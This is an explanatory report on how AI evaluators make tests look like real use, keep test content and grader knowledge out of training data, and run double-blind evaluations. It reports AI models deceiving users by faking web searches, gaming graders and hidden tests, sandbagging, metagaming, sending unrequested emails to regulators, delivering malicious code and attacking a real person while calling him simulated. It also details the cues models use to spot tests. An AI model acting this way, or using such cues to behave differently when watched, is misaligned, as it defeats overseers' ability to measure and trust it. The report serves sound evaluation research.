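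The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live product, which OpenAI can probably reduce. In a retrospective check, an automated search of replayed conversations did find calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the earlier model where it first appeared, so OpenAI could have discovered it before that model's release.

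Agents are harder to replay, because their next step may depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tool results, and gave this simulator four aids: the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

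### Making automated audits more realistic

Replay shows how a model handles situations that users have already created. Evaluators usually have to invent situations to see what a model does when it has an opportunity to sabotage its employer. Many use Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which an auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls.

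Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter, a separate model that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends it back for rewriting if it looks implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the scenarios with more background detail, so that the auditor had less to invent. Claude models' remarks about being tested fell by a median of 47.3% with both changes, 37.2% with the filter alone and 21.7% with the rewritten scenarios alone. Anthropic had refined the scenarios specifically to reduce these remarks, and had no firm evidence about how much the models' unspoken awareness of being tested fell.

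As a side effect, the changes often moved the opportunity to misbehave later in the conversation and surrounded it with mundane material, and some models missed it. A lower rate of misbehaviour may therefore mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

Another approach is to give the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from actual use, as Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) did in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. To measure the effect, they showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from actual use, and asked it which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit.

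In five scenarios that tempted a model to cheat by altering a failing software test, the real materials raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge also described the audits as "too clean" much less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating didn't change significantly in the more realistic audits. The original audits may therefore have measured this behaviour fairly well, or the new ones may still have been too easy to recognise.

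Real materials helped much less when the scenario was unusual. In one such scenario, the model learned that a newer version was about to replace it and that it could prevent its shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero with real materials alone. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and combining the rewrite with real materials raised it to 19.3%.

### Letting the tested model improve its own test

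Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used the tested model's own sense of what looks fake. Their method, critique refinement, works like this at every turn of an audit:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A separate copy of the tested model criticises the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
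3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more real.

In the main experiments, the auditor started with four drafts, put each through two rounds of criticism, and then had a copy of the tested model choose among the four results in a knockout contest.

A realism win rate also sets a minimum for the total variation distance. If the judge picks the audit as real with probability *w*, it ranks the audit as more test-like with probability 1 − *w*, which is the judge's AUROC. When the distance is *d*, no detector can have an AUROC above 1 − (1 − *d*)²/2, so *d* must be at least 1 − √(2*w*). The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the win rates that Ahlqvist and colleagues measured.

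| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, critique refinement | Minimum distance, ordinary audit | Minimum distance, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The test–deployment gap could therefore still be very large, even for the improved audits of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Some of the distance arises because the real transcripts came from a small sample of ordinary conversations and the audits dealt with much stranger situations, not because the simulation is flawed. The bound also allows for a model that exploits every difference it can detect, and Ahlqvist and colleagues note that current models rarely appear to game these evaluations.

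Models also behaved differently in more realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused openly harmful requests in ordinary audits, but in realistic ones it sometimes went along with the same kind of harm when a plausible colleague introduced it gradually as part of routine work. GPT-5.5, by contrast, scored lower for worrying behaviour in the realistic audits. Many of its worst actions in ordinary audits were drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits lacked the extreme conditions that triggered them.

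Optimising for realism can also make an audit serve its purpose less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, audits of GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for following the intended scenario before critique refinement and 0.73 after it. The cause was GPT-5.5's feedback, which mentioned the purpose of the audit in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 gave the feedback instead, the audits stayed closer to their scenarios. Using the tested model as critic also gives it some influence over its own test, which a scheming model could abuse, though Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this.

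For coding agents, the researchers ran the tested model inside the software that real users run, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and intercepted its traffic so that the auditor could supply the tool results. This raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the other three models were not statistically significant. Combining the real software with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every model, but GPT-5.5's was still only 9%.

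### Removing the format of a test

Benchmark questions often have an obvious format, such as lettered options or a formal instruction that no user would write. Evaluators can reword them without changing their meaning. How much this helps depends on which cues the model uses to recognise a test.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six open-weight models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the explanations relied on formatting or artificial details such as made-up names. In models with about 12 to 14 billion parameters, roughly 60% did, and about 35% of the explanations recalled a known benchmark or considered the purpose of the question.

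A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the researchers also measured how much each token contributed to the answer in two models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one, which suggests that the larger model drew on more of the prompt.

Singh and Chaudhary then combined two remedies. An editing model replaced test-like phrases with equivalents that are more typical of real use, and steering reduced the remaining internal signal. They tried this on 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests:

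| Model | Both | Editing only | Steering only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 78.0% | 48.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.0% | 56.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.5% | 40.5% | 39.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 69.5% | 59.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 66.5% | 46.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.0% | 39.0% | 25.5% |

Editing and steering together changed a model's answer from "test" to "real use" 70.58% of the time on average, compared with 48.2% for editing alone and 27.0% for steering alone. If the two had worked independently, the combination would have changed only about 62% of answers, so each seems to make the other somewhat more effective.

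These figures overstate how useful the method is to an evaluator. They only count changes in one direction, so a treatment that made a model label everything as real would score 100%. A changed answer also doesn't show that the model would behave differently. The largest of these models is very small by current standards, and Singh and Chaudhary expect editing to work less well on models with 70 billion parameters or more, which probably rely less on surface features.

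### Measuring suspicion without mentioning tests

Evaluators who disguise a test need to know whether the disguise worked, but asking the model may arouse suspicion. Concept poisoning is an attempt to measure a model's suspicion covertly. Researchers train the model to associate a meaningless signal with an idea, then check whether it produces the signal in situations that might evoke the idea.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on tasks involving texts about AI, teaching it to begin its reply with "esk" if the text was about evaluation and "elm" if it was about deployment. The texts discussed both topics only in general terms, because specific examples would have taught the model the researchers' own assumptions about what a test looks like. The researchers then gave the model ordinary benchmark questions and real user messages, and compared the probabilities of "esk" and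 "elm" as the first token of its reply. With the best-performing cut-off, this comparison correctly classified about 65% of the prompts.

That is too inaccurate to confirm that a test looks like ordinary use to the model. The training also changes the model, so the evaluator is testing a slightly different model from the one users will get. The researchers also tried putting the signals into prompts to make the model believe it was in a test or in real use, but the effect was weak, and the training had made the model more suspicious of tests in general. They eventually abandoned the approach. A capable enough model might also notice the association and suppress it.

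### What realism can't supply

Real traffic contains few of the situations that matter most for safety. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has less than a 10% chance of including one. A 95% chance would take about 30 million. Evaluators could replay more of the risky conversations and correct for this statistically, but that doesn't help if a new model's abilities create situations that no earlier user could have encountered.

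Privacy also limits which conversations can be replayed. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about the people and companies that share the least, including some whose work may be the most sensitive.

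Outside evaluators usually can't replay private conversations because developers can't share them, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time. That makes them somewhat useful to outsiders, but WildChat contains only old chats, and nobody has shown that a public collection would work as well for agents.

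A realistic test also becomes less convincing as models improve. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, ordinary Petri audits had a win rate of 66% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the tested model and the judge, but only 3% with the much stronger Opus 4.7. Critique refinement can make use of a stronger model's greater ability to spot flaws, and it raised the win rate with Opus 4.7 to 11%, but that is still far below Haiku's 66% without refinement.

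### How the UK AI Security Institute handled the problem

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tried to separate flaws in its simulations from the strangeness of its scenarios. Souly and colleagues reverse-engineered Claude Code and built an imitation of it on top of Petri. They then took ordinary tasks from the institute's own Claude Code sessions and had models do them again in the simulation. Because the tasks were the same, any difference a model detected between the two versions had to come from the simulated environment.

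Most of the models did no better than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the simulation 62% of the time. By the formula for win rates, the total variation distance is then at least 0.13 and could be larger, so near-chance accuracy doesn't guarantee a small gap. All the models still recognised the institute's sabotage scenarios more easily, often because the stakes were so high. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they warned that a model might commit it only when confident that nobody would catch it.

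This success seems to have shrunk with later models. Ahlqvist and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, repeated the exercise with newer models and 50 real coding tasks. Neither of their techniques on its own reached a win rate of 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, compared with the 38% implied by the earlier result for Opus 4.5. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Ahlqvist and colleagues compared each simulation with the original session for the same task. They also report that in a later sabotage evaluation by the institute, some models wrote that they suspected a test in 17–21% of audits.

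The institute faced a harder case after July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer during one of the institute's hacking exercises while stating that the person was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether other models would do the same. The researchers checked separately whether a model believed its surroundings were simulated, which can increase misbehaviour, and whether it believed someone was testing its alignment, which can reduce misbehaviour.

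GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% and the other models in less than 10%. The researchers left Astra out of their re-creations of the original incident because they could not trust the conclusions. In the new exercises, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, but the researchers could not say how often it would do so on the real internet.

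Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test.

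They recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence of a fault, even if the model says that nothing is real. Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was not real, and some models say similar things in ordinary use too. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model has recognised that it is in an alignment test.

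## Can knowledge of tests and graders be kept out of a model's training?

Even a well-disguised test may fail if the model's training data described it. When Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning, and it almost certainly learned those names from its training data. Developers can try to filter out information about tests and evaluators, and evaluators can avoid publishing it or sending it to developers. Secrecy works fairly well for test questions, which evaluators can replace if they leak, but much less well for graders' preferences, because the rewards a model receives in training reveal them.

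### How test content gets into training data

Most test content gets into training data because somebody published it. Researchers release a benchmark, other people copy its questions to code repositories and forums, and developers collect those pages as training text. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Memorization is a likelier explanation for such a large drop than difficulty, though the recent problems may have been harder.

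The damage from contamination can grow from one generation of models to the next. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that contamination inflates scores more when there is more of it and when the model is larger.

A paper about a sabotage test usually describes the scenario, quotes some of the prompts and explains what the researchers counted as misbehaviour. A model trained on the paper could learn what such tests look like, even though there may be no answer key to memorise. METR noticed that GPT-5 used the word "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation, apparently after Redwood Research, a safety organisation. In their work on metagaming for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model they studied wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in five alignment tests. A model is unlikely to have learned that name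 from rewards alone.

A test can also leak when an evaluator runs it. Most outsiders can reach a commercial model only through its developer's servers, so the developer receives every question in full. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, a US college entrance exam, whose candidates have limited memories and are unlikely to spread the questions widely. A developer can store every prompt, and even one that has promised not to might accidentally let some into its training data.

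ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has a fully hidden set of questions for this reason. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), Bucknall, Trager and Osborne explain that OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" set, not the hidden one. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) also reports a semi-private score, on the newer ARC-AGI-2. The best-protected questions are therefore not used to test some of the models that people most want to compare.

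### Canary strings and filters

A canary string is a long random identifier that a benchmark's creators put in each of its files so that model developers can find those files in their training data and delete them. The string also helps detect contamination. A model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on a document containing it, since the chance of guessing a random 128-bit identifier is about one in 10^38. That document may not have contained any test questions, though, because people also quote canary strings when they discuss them.

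The string protects only the copies that include it. People who paste a question into a forum or translate it will usually leave the string out. Developers can also search for long runs of words that match the questions, but they will miss reworded versions.

Even a good filter leaves some copies behind. Suppose a question appears in 200 documents and a filter has a 95% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. On average, ten copies will remain, and the chance of removing all 200 is less than one in 25,000. Removing most of them is still worthwhile because it reduces how much contamination inflates test scores.

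Documents about evaluations are harder to filter because it's unclear where to stop. A developer could remove papers on alignment tests, but system cards, news stories and forum discussions describe the same tests. Removing all of these would make the model less useful to anyone studying AI safety, and it wouldn't stop the model from noticing that a situation is contrived. During reinforcement learning that included no alignment tasks, o3 became ten times as likely to mention alignment tests in its reasoning when given one, so some of this awareness comes from the training process rather than from new documents.

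Evaluators can reduce how much test material needs to be filtered from training data. CAISI, the centre within NIST that tests AI models, suggests that benchmark developers share written solutions only on request, or make them harder for automated programs to collect. Reviewers need these solutions to recognise when a model has taken a shortcut, so withholding them completely would make cheating harder to detect.

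### Hiding the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator

A private test set mostly avoids the filtering problem, but to run the test, either the evaluator has to send the questions to the developer or the developer has to give the evaluator the model's weights (its parameters). Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator the unencrypted weights of a frontier model just to protect a benchmark.

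Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. Let *P*_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*_M the information that the owner needs from the evaluator. *P*_E and *R*_E are the same for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when each side needs something that the other wants to hide:

*P*_M ∩ *R*_E ≠ ∅ and *P*_E ∩ *R*_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need the weights to study the model's activations, and the developer may want to see the prompts to investigate a bad result. Bucknall and colleagues argued that existing arrangements rarely considered the evaluator's privacy.

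In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners tried a technical solution. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind for a proprietary frontier-class model. "Double-blind" here means that neither side sees the other's secrets. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

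The tests ran in a secure enclave, an isolated environment that encrypts everything it holds in memory. The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so the company that owns the computer can't read the data. The chip also signs a hash, a short fingerprint of all the software in the enclave that changes if anyone alters the software. This signed statement is called an attestation. The intended procedure works like this:

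1. One party starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special privileges.
2. Both parties request the attestation and check that the hash matches the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the prompts and the test code. Each can black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
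4. Each party reviews the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
5. When both parties have approved the code, the enclave runs it and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

The approved list lets each side accept code that it can't fully read. An evaluator needs to know only that none of a developer's multiplications and additions can copy a prompt to another computer, not how the developer has arranged them.

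The table shows who could see what in AVERI's test, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that coordinated the test.

| Material | Google DeepMind | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's weights | Visible | Hidden |
| Test prompts | Hidden | Visible |
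| Gemini's answers | Hidden | Visible |
| Findings | A confidential report from AVERI | Visible |

This is a big advance on a 2024 trial in which neither side risked anything, because Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used the same software with only the small, public GPT-2 model and five rows of a biology dataset.

### What the hardware doesn't guarantee

The pilot did not fully meet its own standard. AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code or check it all against the approved list, because rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also can't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

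These gaps matter more because Google owned both the model and the cloud. In the full design, nobody can read the data unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. That safeguard is weaker when the cloud provider is also the company the prompts are meant to be hidden from, as it was here. The pilot therefore protects better against accidental leaks than against a developer determined to read the questions. An evaluator could get a stronger guarantee by using a different company's cloud and verifying the attestation itself.

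An attestation also doesn't prove that the weights in the enclave are the ones users get. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could test one version of a model and release another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let evaluators tell versions apart without learning how they work. Somebody would still have to verify that the identifier belongs to the released model.

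The method should become practical for larger models, but the pilot doesn't show this. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that fits on a single Nvidia H100 chip, while the largest models need many linked machines. The encryption adds less than 5% to computing costs, so these are unlikely to be the obstacle. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort.

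Even a perfect enclave hides the prompts only from the developer, because the model has to read them to answer. A model can recognise a prompt as a test without having seen it before. GPT-5.2 recognised almost all transcripts from traditional tests, and an enclave would not change that.

A model can also try to discover hidden information while it works on a task. Højmark and colleagues report that METR found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol putting exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. An enclave could stop the model from sending this information to its developer, but not from using it to raise its score.

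Bucknall and colleagues list the training data, the model's internal activations and a version of the model without safeguards among the things an evaluator may need besides a way to submit secret prompts. They note that GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, looks less impressive if its training data may have included many similar drawings. An evaluator who can't inspect the training data can't easily tell whether a high score reflects ability or contamination.

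### Who checks a private test?

Keeping a test secret protects it from developers, but it also prevents everyone else from finding its mistakes. If a private benchmark is described as a measure of general intelligence but mostly contains programming questions, users can't tell that the description is wrong. Researchers can't check the answer key or find out why a model failed. Private leaderboards may also rank the same models differently, with no way for anyone to find out why.

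Private evaluators may have conflicts of interest too. Scale AI runs SEAL, a set of leaderboards with undisclosed questions, and also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that such a company could shape a benchmark in ways that favour its customers, perhaps unintentionally. This risk justifies scrutiny, but it doesn't show that Scale AI has done so.

The double-blind pilot has the same weakness. *Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, half of whom list Google as an affiliation. The partners published how they protected the test but no safety score for Gemini.

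AVERI tries to avoid conflicts of interest by limiting who can pay it. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment for the pilot and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. Its head, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that companies pay for audits but don't choose the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) calls for independent auditors with secure access to non-public information. The public would then have to trust the auditor's account of evidence it can't see, so the auditor's independence would matter even more.

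### Public design, private content

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answer key and scoring rules private. They would make public a statement of what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does measure it.

The SAT works roughly this way. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST has used a similar approach to test face recognition software. It runs all the vendors' products on the same hidden images, publishes detailed reports on the results, and often keeps the images secret even after a test is over.

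Dividing a benchmark this way makes sense because an evaluator can replace test questions after a leak, much as a cryptographer can change a key. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works, and rely only on the secrecy of the key. The purpose of a test is much harder to keep secret, and changing it would mean building a different test.

Bucknall and colleagues disagree about part of the design, noting that evaluators may have reason to hide their methods and metrics as well as their questions, since a developer that knows the metric may build a model just to satisfy it. Publishing the aim of a capability test does limited harm if the questions cover that aim well, because training a model to translate better is a legitimate way to raise its translation score. Publishing the design of a propensity test is riskier. A paper explaining that a test tempts models to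 sabotage invented companies could teach future models to recognise such companies, even if every prompt remains private.

As a compromise, CAISI recommends that evaluators publish transcripts from a representative subset of tasks and keep the others hidden. Public transcripts have already helped expose errors. After researchers discovered that models could find solutions in the version history of SWE-bench tasks, outsiders used the benchmark's published logs to check how much this had affected its leaderboard. CAISI suggests that evaluators who can't share any transcripts publish the test settings and explain how they checked for cheating.

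MLCommons, the industry group that runs AILuminate, has released 1,200 demonstration prompts from a benchmark that uses more than 24,000. A public subset this large shows what the questions look like and can also help detect models that were trained on it. If the public prompts are a random sample, a model that wasn't trained on them and answers about 90% of the hidden prompts safely should usually have a public score within about 1.7 percentage points of its hidden score. If a later model's public score is higher than its hidden score by much more than that, the model has probably been trained on the public prompts. The comparison can't show whether the hidden prompts measure the right thing, or whether models recognise both sets as tests.

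### Models learn what graders reward

Evaluators can replace leaked questions, but a learned preference for pleasing graders carries over to new questions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately created a model with this preference. They wrote documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and penalise answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

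The researchers first trained a model on the documents, which barely changed how often it exploited any of the biases. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them, and it began to exploit the other five as well, although it had not been rewarded for doing so. The model therefore learned about the graders from the documents and learned to act on that knowledge through reward.

Filtering out the documents would have prevented the model from learning about the five extra biases, but it wouldn't have removed the model's tendency to please graders. When the researchers put a news article about a new bias into a prompt, the model exploited that bias too. Training data seldom describes real graders' weaknesses so explicitly, so reading about them probably plays a smaller part in ordinary training than it did here.

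The experiment also shows why auditors want access to training data. Four teams tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three that could inspect the model and its training data found the hidden objective, partly by finding the documents about biases. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it. Four teams are too few for a firm comparison, and the invented documents gave the successful teams an unusually clear clue.

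### The tendency can arise in ordinary training

The OpenAI model that answered 4 when a user asked for an odd number had received no special training to please graders. Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly checkpoints from the same training run depended on their beliefs about graders. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. If *R* is how often a copy breaks a promise to be honest in order to complete a task, then

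effect of the grader = *R*(grader rewards completion) − *R*(grader rewards honesty)

The same kind of documents had almost five times the effect after more reinforcement learning. The two rates differed by 78 percentage points for a late checkpoint (87% and 9%) and by 16 points for an earlier one (40% and 24%).

If the documents had described only the grader's preference, the model might have followed it because it inferred that its developers wanted the same thing. Giving the leadership the opposite preference rules this out. The researchers also taught the models about coding-style preferences attributed to graders, users, OpenAI's leadership or fictional EU laws. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its choices between the other three changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not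 just more obedient.

None of these checkpoints had been through safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. The researchers also designed their documents to be unusually influential, and trained each copy of the model on about 20 million tokens of them with no ordinary text. A few web pages about graders would probably affect a model much less.

Later alignment training doesn't reliably remove reasoning about graders, or metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 at the end of its capabilities training with the released model. On an impossible coding task, the share of runs with metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of sandbagging, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a third test, where the model had an incentive to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.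 OpenAI can't yet tell whether training improved the model's motives in the third test or just stopped it from writing about graders.

Evidence suggests that newer models reason about graders without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's activations during reinforcement learning and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic steered the model away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The representation was therefore helping the model score well, which would explain why training strengthened it.

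Other recent work also suggests this. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on whether someone is overseeing it, even when the training doesn't reward scheming. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its future behaviour.

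### Can a model identify its grader?

A model could do even better if it knew which grader it faced, since graders have different preferences. Atla, a company that trains AI models to judge other models, designed an experiment to test this. The tested model has several conversations with the same judge. In one it is told the judge's true identity, in another a false identity, and in a third nothing about who the judge is. The judge doesn't know what the model has been told.

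Atla's experiment tests whether a model can infer something about its judge, which it can if it names the right one more often than chance. With four possible judges, guessing is right 25% of the time, so naming the right one 40% of the time over many conversations would be clear evidence. The experiment also tests whether the model can adapt its answers to the judge, by checking if it scores higher when told the judge's true identity than when told a false one. Atla published only the design, and no results appear to have followed.

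Even if models turn out to be poor at identifying individual graders, they can gain a lot by learning the preferences many graders share.

### Hiding people from the model

A more radical idea is to train a model without the information about people it would need to predict what they will reward. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered this in a 2021 post, *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He worried that a model might learn to answer questions by predicting what a human would say, which he called the instrumental policy, instead of answering honestly. Both approaches give the same answer whenever the human is right, so rewarding answers that humans agree with can't distinguish between them.

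A model that knew little about humans, or about how its training worked, would find prediction harder, so honest answers might be the easier thing to learn. Christiano agreed that hiding all information about humans would block one way the instrumental policy could arise, in which the model answers questions by reusing its existing picture of human thinking.

But he doubted that developers could hide enough. Almost anything people have made reveals something about how they think, so a model that studied only buildings and tools could still learn which categories humans find natural. The training answers are a more basic problem because they show how humans describe the world. A model could compare these answers with its own observations and work out what humans believe, even if it had never read a sentence about humans.

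Christiano's broadest objection was to "security through obscurity". Facts about human judgement stay much the same while models get better at working things out, so a fact that one model can't discover may be obvious to its successor. Developers can't change human nature the way they can replace a leaked test question. He preferred methods that would still work if the model understood humans and its training well.

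Christiano saw some promise in making the training process too complex for a model to predict by including other AI systems in it. He compared this to keeping a key secret or giving the defender more computing power, rather than hiding how the system works. A developer might apply the idea by drawing graders at random from a large, changing pool, as an evaluator can do with test tasks. This would hide the differences between graders from the model, but not the preferences they all share.

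A commenter suggested making a model forget a secret by training it so that an adversary, a second AI system, can't extract the secret from its internal states. A reply pointed out that this works only if the adversary doesn't already know the secret. That is easy to ensure for a random number, which can differ each time, but hard for facts about people, because developers can't repeat the whole training process in worlds where humans are different. The adversary might learn those facts on its own, in which case its success wouldn't show whether the model knew them.

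### Why private preference training doesn't hide shared tastes

Differential privacy can also protect the people whose judgements train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices and then scores new answers. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer *A* to answer *B* is

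P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))))

where *r* is the reward that the model is trying to estimate. If people prefer *A* 65% of the time, *r*(*A*) exceeds *r*(*B*) by about 0.62.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) protects the whole record, including the prompt and both answers, whereas many private methods protect only the person's choice between the answers. The prompt is protected because it may describe the user's job or illness. The method applies differential privacy when training the reward model, then uses that model to choose among answers from an existing language model. The second step causes no further privacy loss.

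This limits what anyone can learn about a single record, but the aim is still to recover the common reward *r* as accurately as possible. Cho and Sun measure success by how close the final model comes to the best one under that reward. If most people reward flattery, a successful private method will recover that preference.

Suppose 10,000 people each compare a flattering answer with a plain one, and 65% choose the flattering answer. The developer protects each choice with the coin-flipping method described earlier, so each report is true with probability 3/4. About 57.5% of the reports will favour flattery. The developer can work back from this to 65%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Each person can plausibly deny having chosen the flattering answer, but the reward model still learns to score flattery higher.

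Hiding the shared taste for flattery would require much stronger protection, because the result would have to stay almost the same even if all 6,500 people who chose flattery changed their minds. To keep the total ε for this group at 1, the developer would need an ε of about 0.00015 for each person. Each report would then be true only about 50.004% of the time. With that much noise, the reward model wouldn't learn that people like flattery or that they like correct answers.

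Private training could still stop a model from learning one person's quirks if the guarantee covers all of that person's judgements. If it covers only single records, the protection weakens with each record the person supplies. And if a single AI grader supplies every judgement, protecting that grader would let the model learn almost nothing from the data.

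## Is it better to hide the test or to train models to behave the same when tested?

Every way of hiding a test depends on the model failing to work something out, and newer models can generally work out more. Some researchers would therefore rather train models to behave the same whether or not they recognise a test. This training reduces the first factor in the formula for the test–deployment gap, (*q* − *r*) × (*h* − *f*), which is how much a model's behaviour depends on its belief about whether it is being tested. It doesn't change the belief itself.

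### The case against relying on concealment

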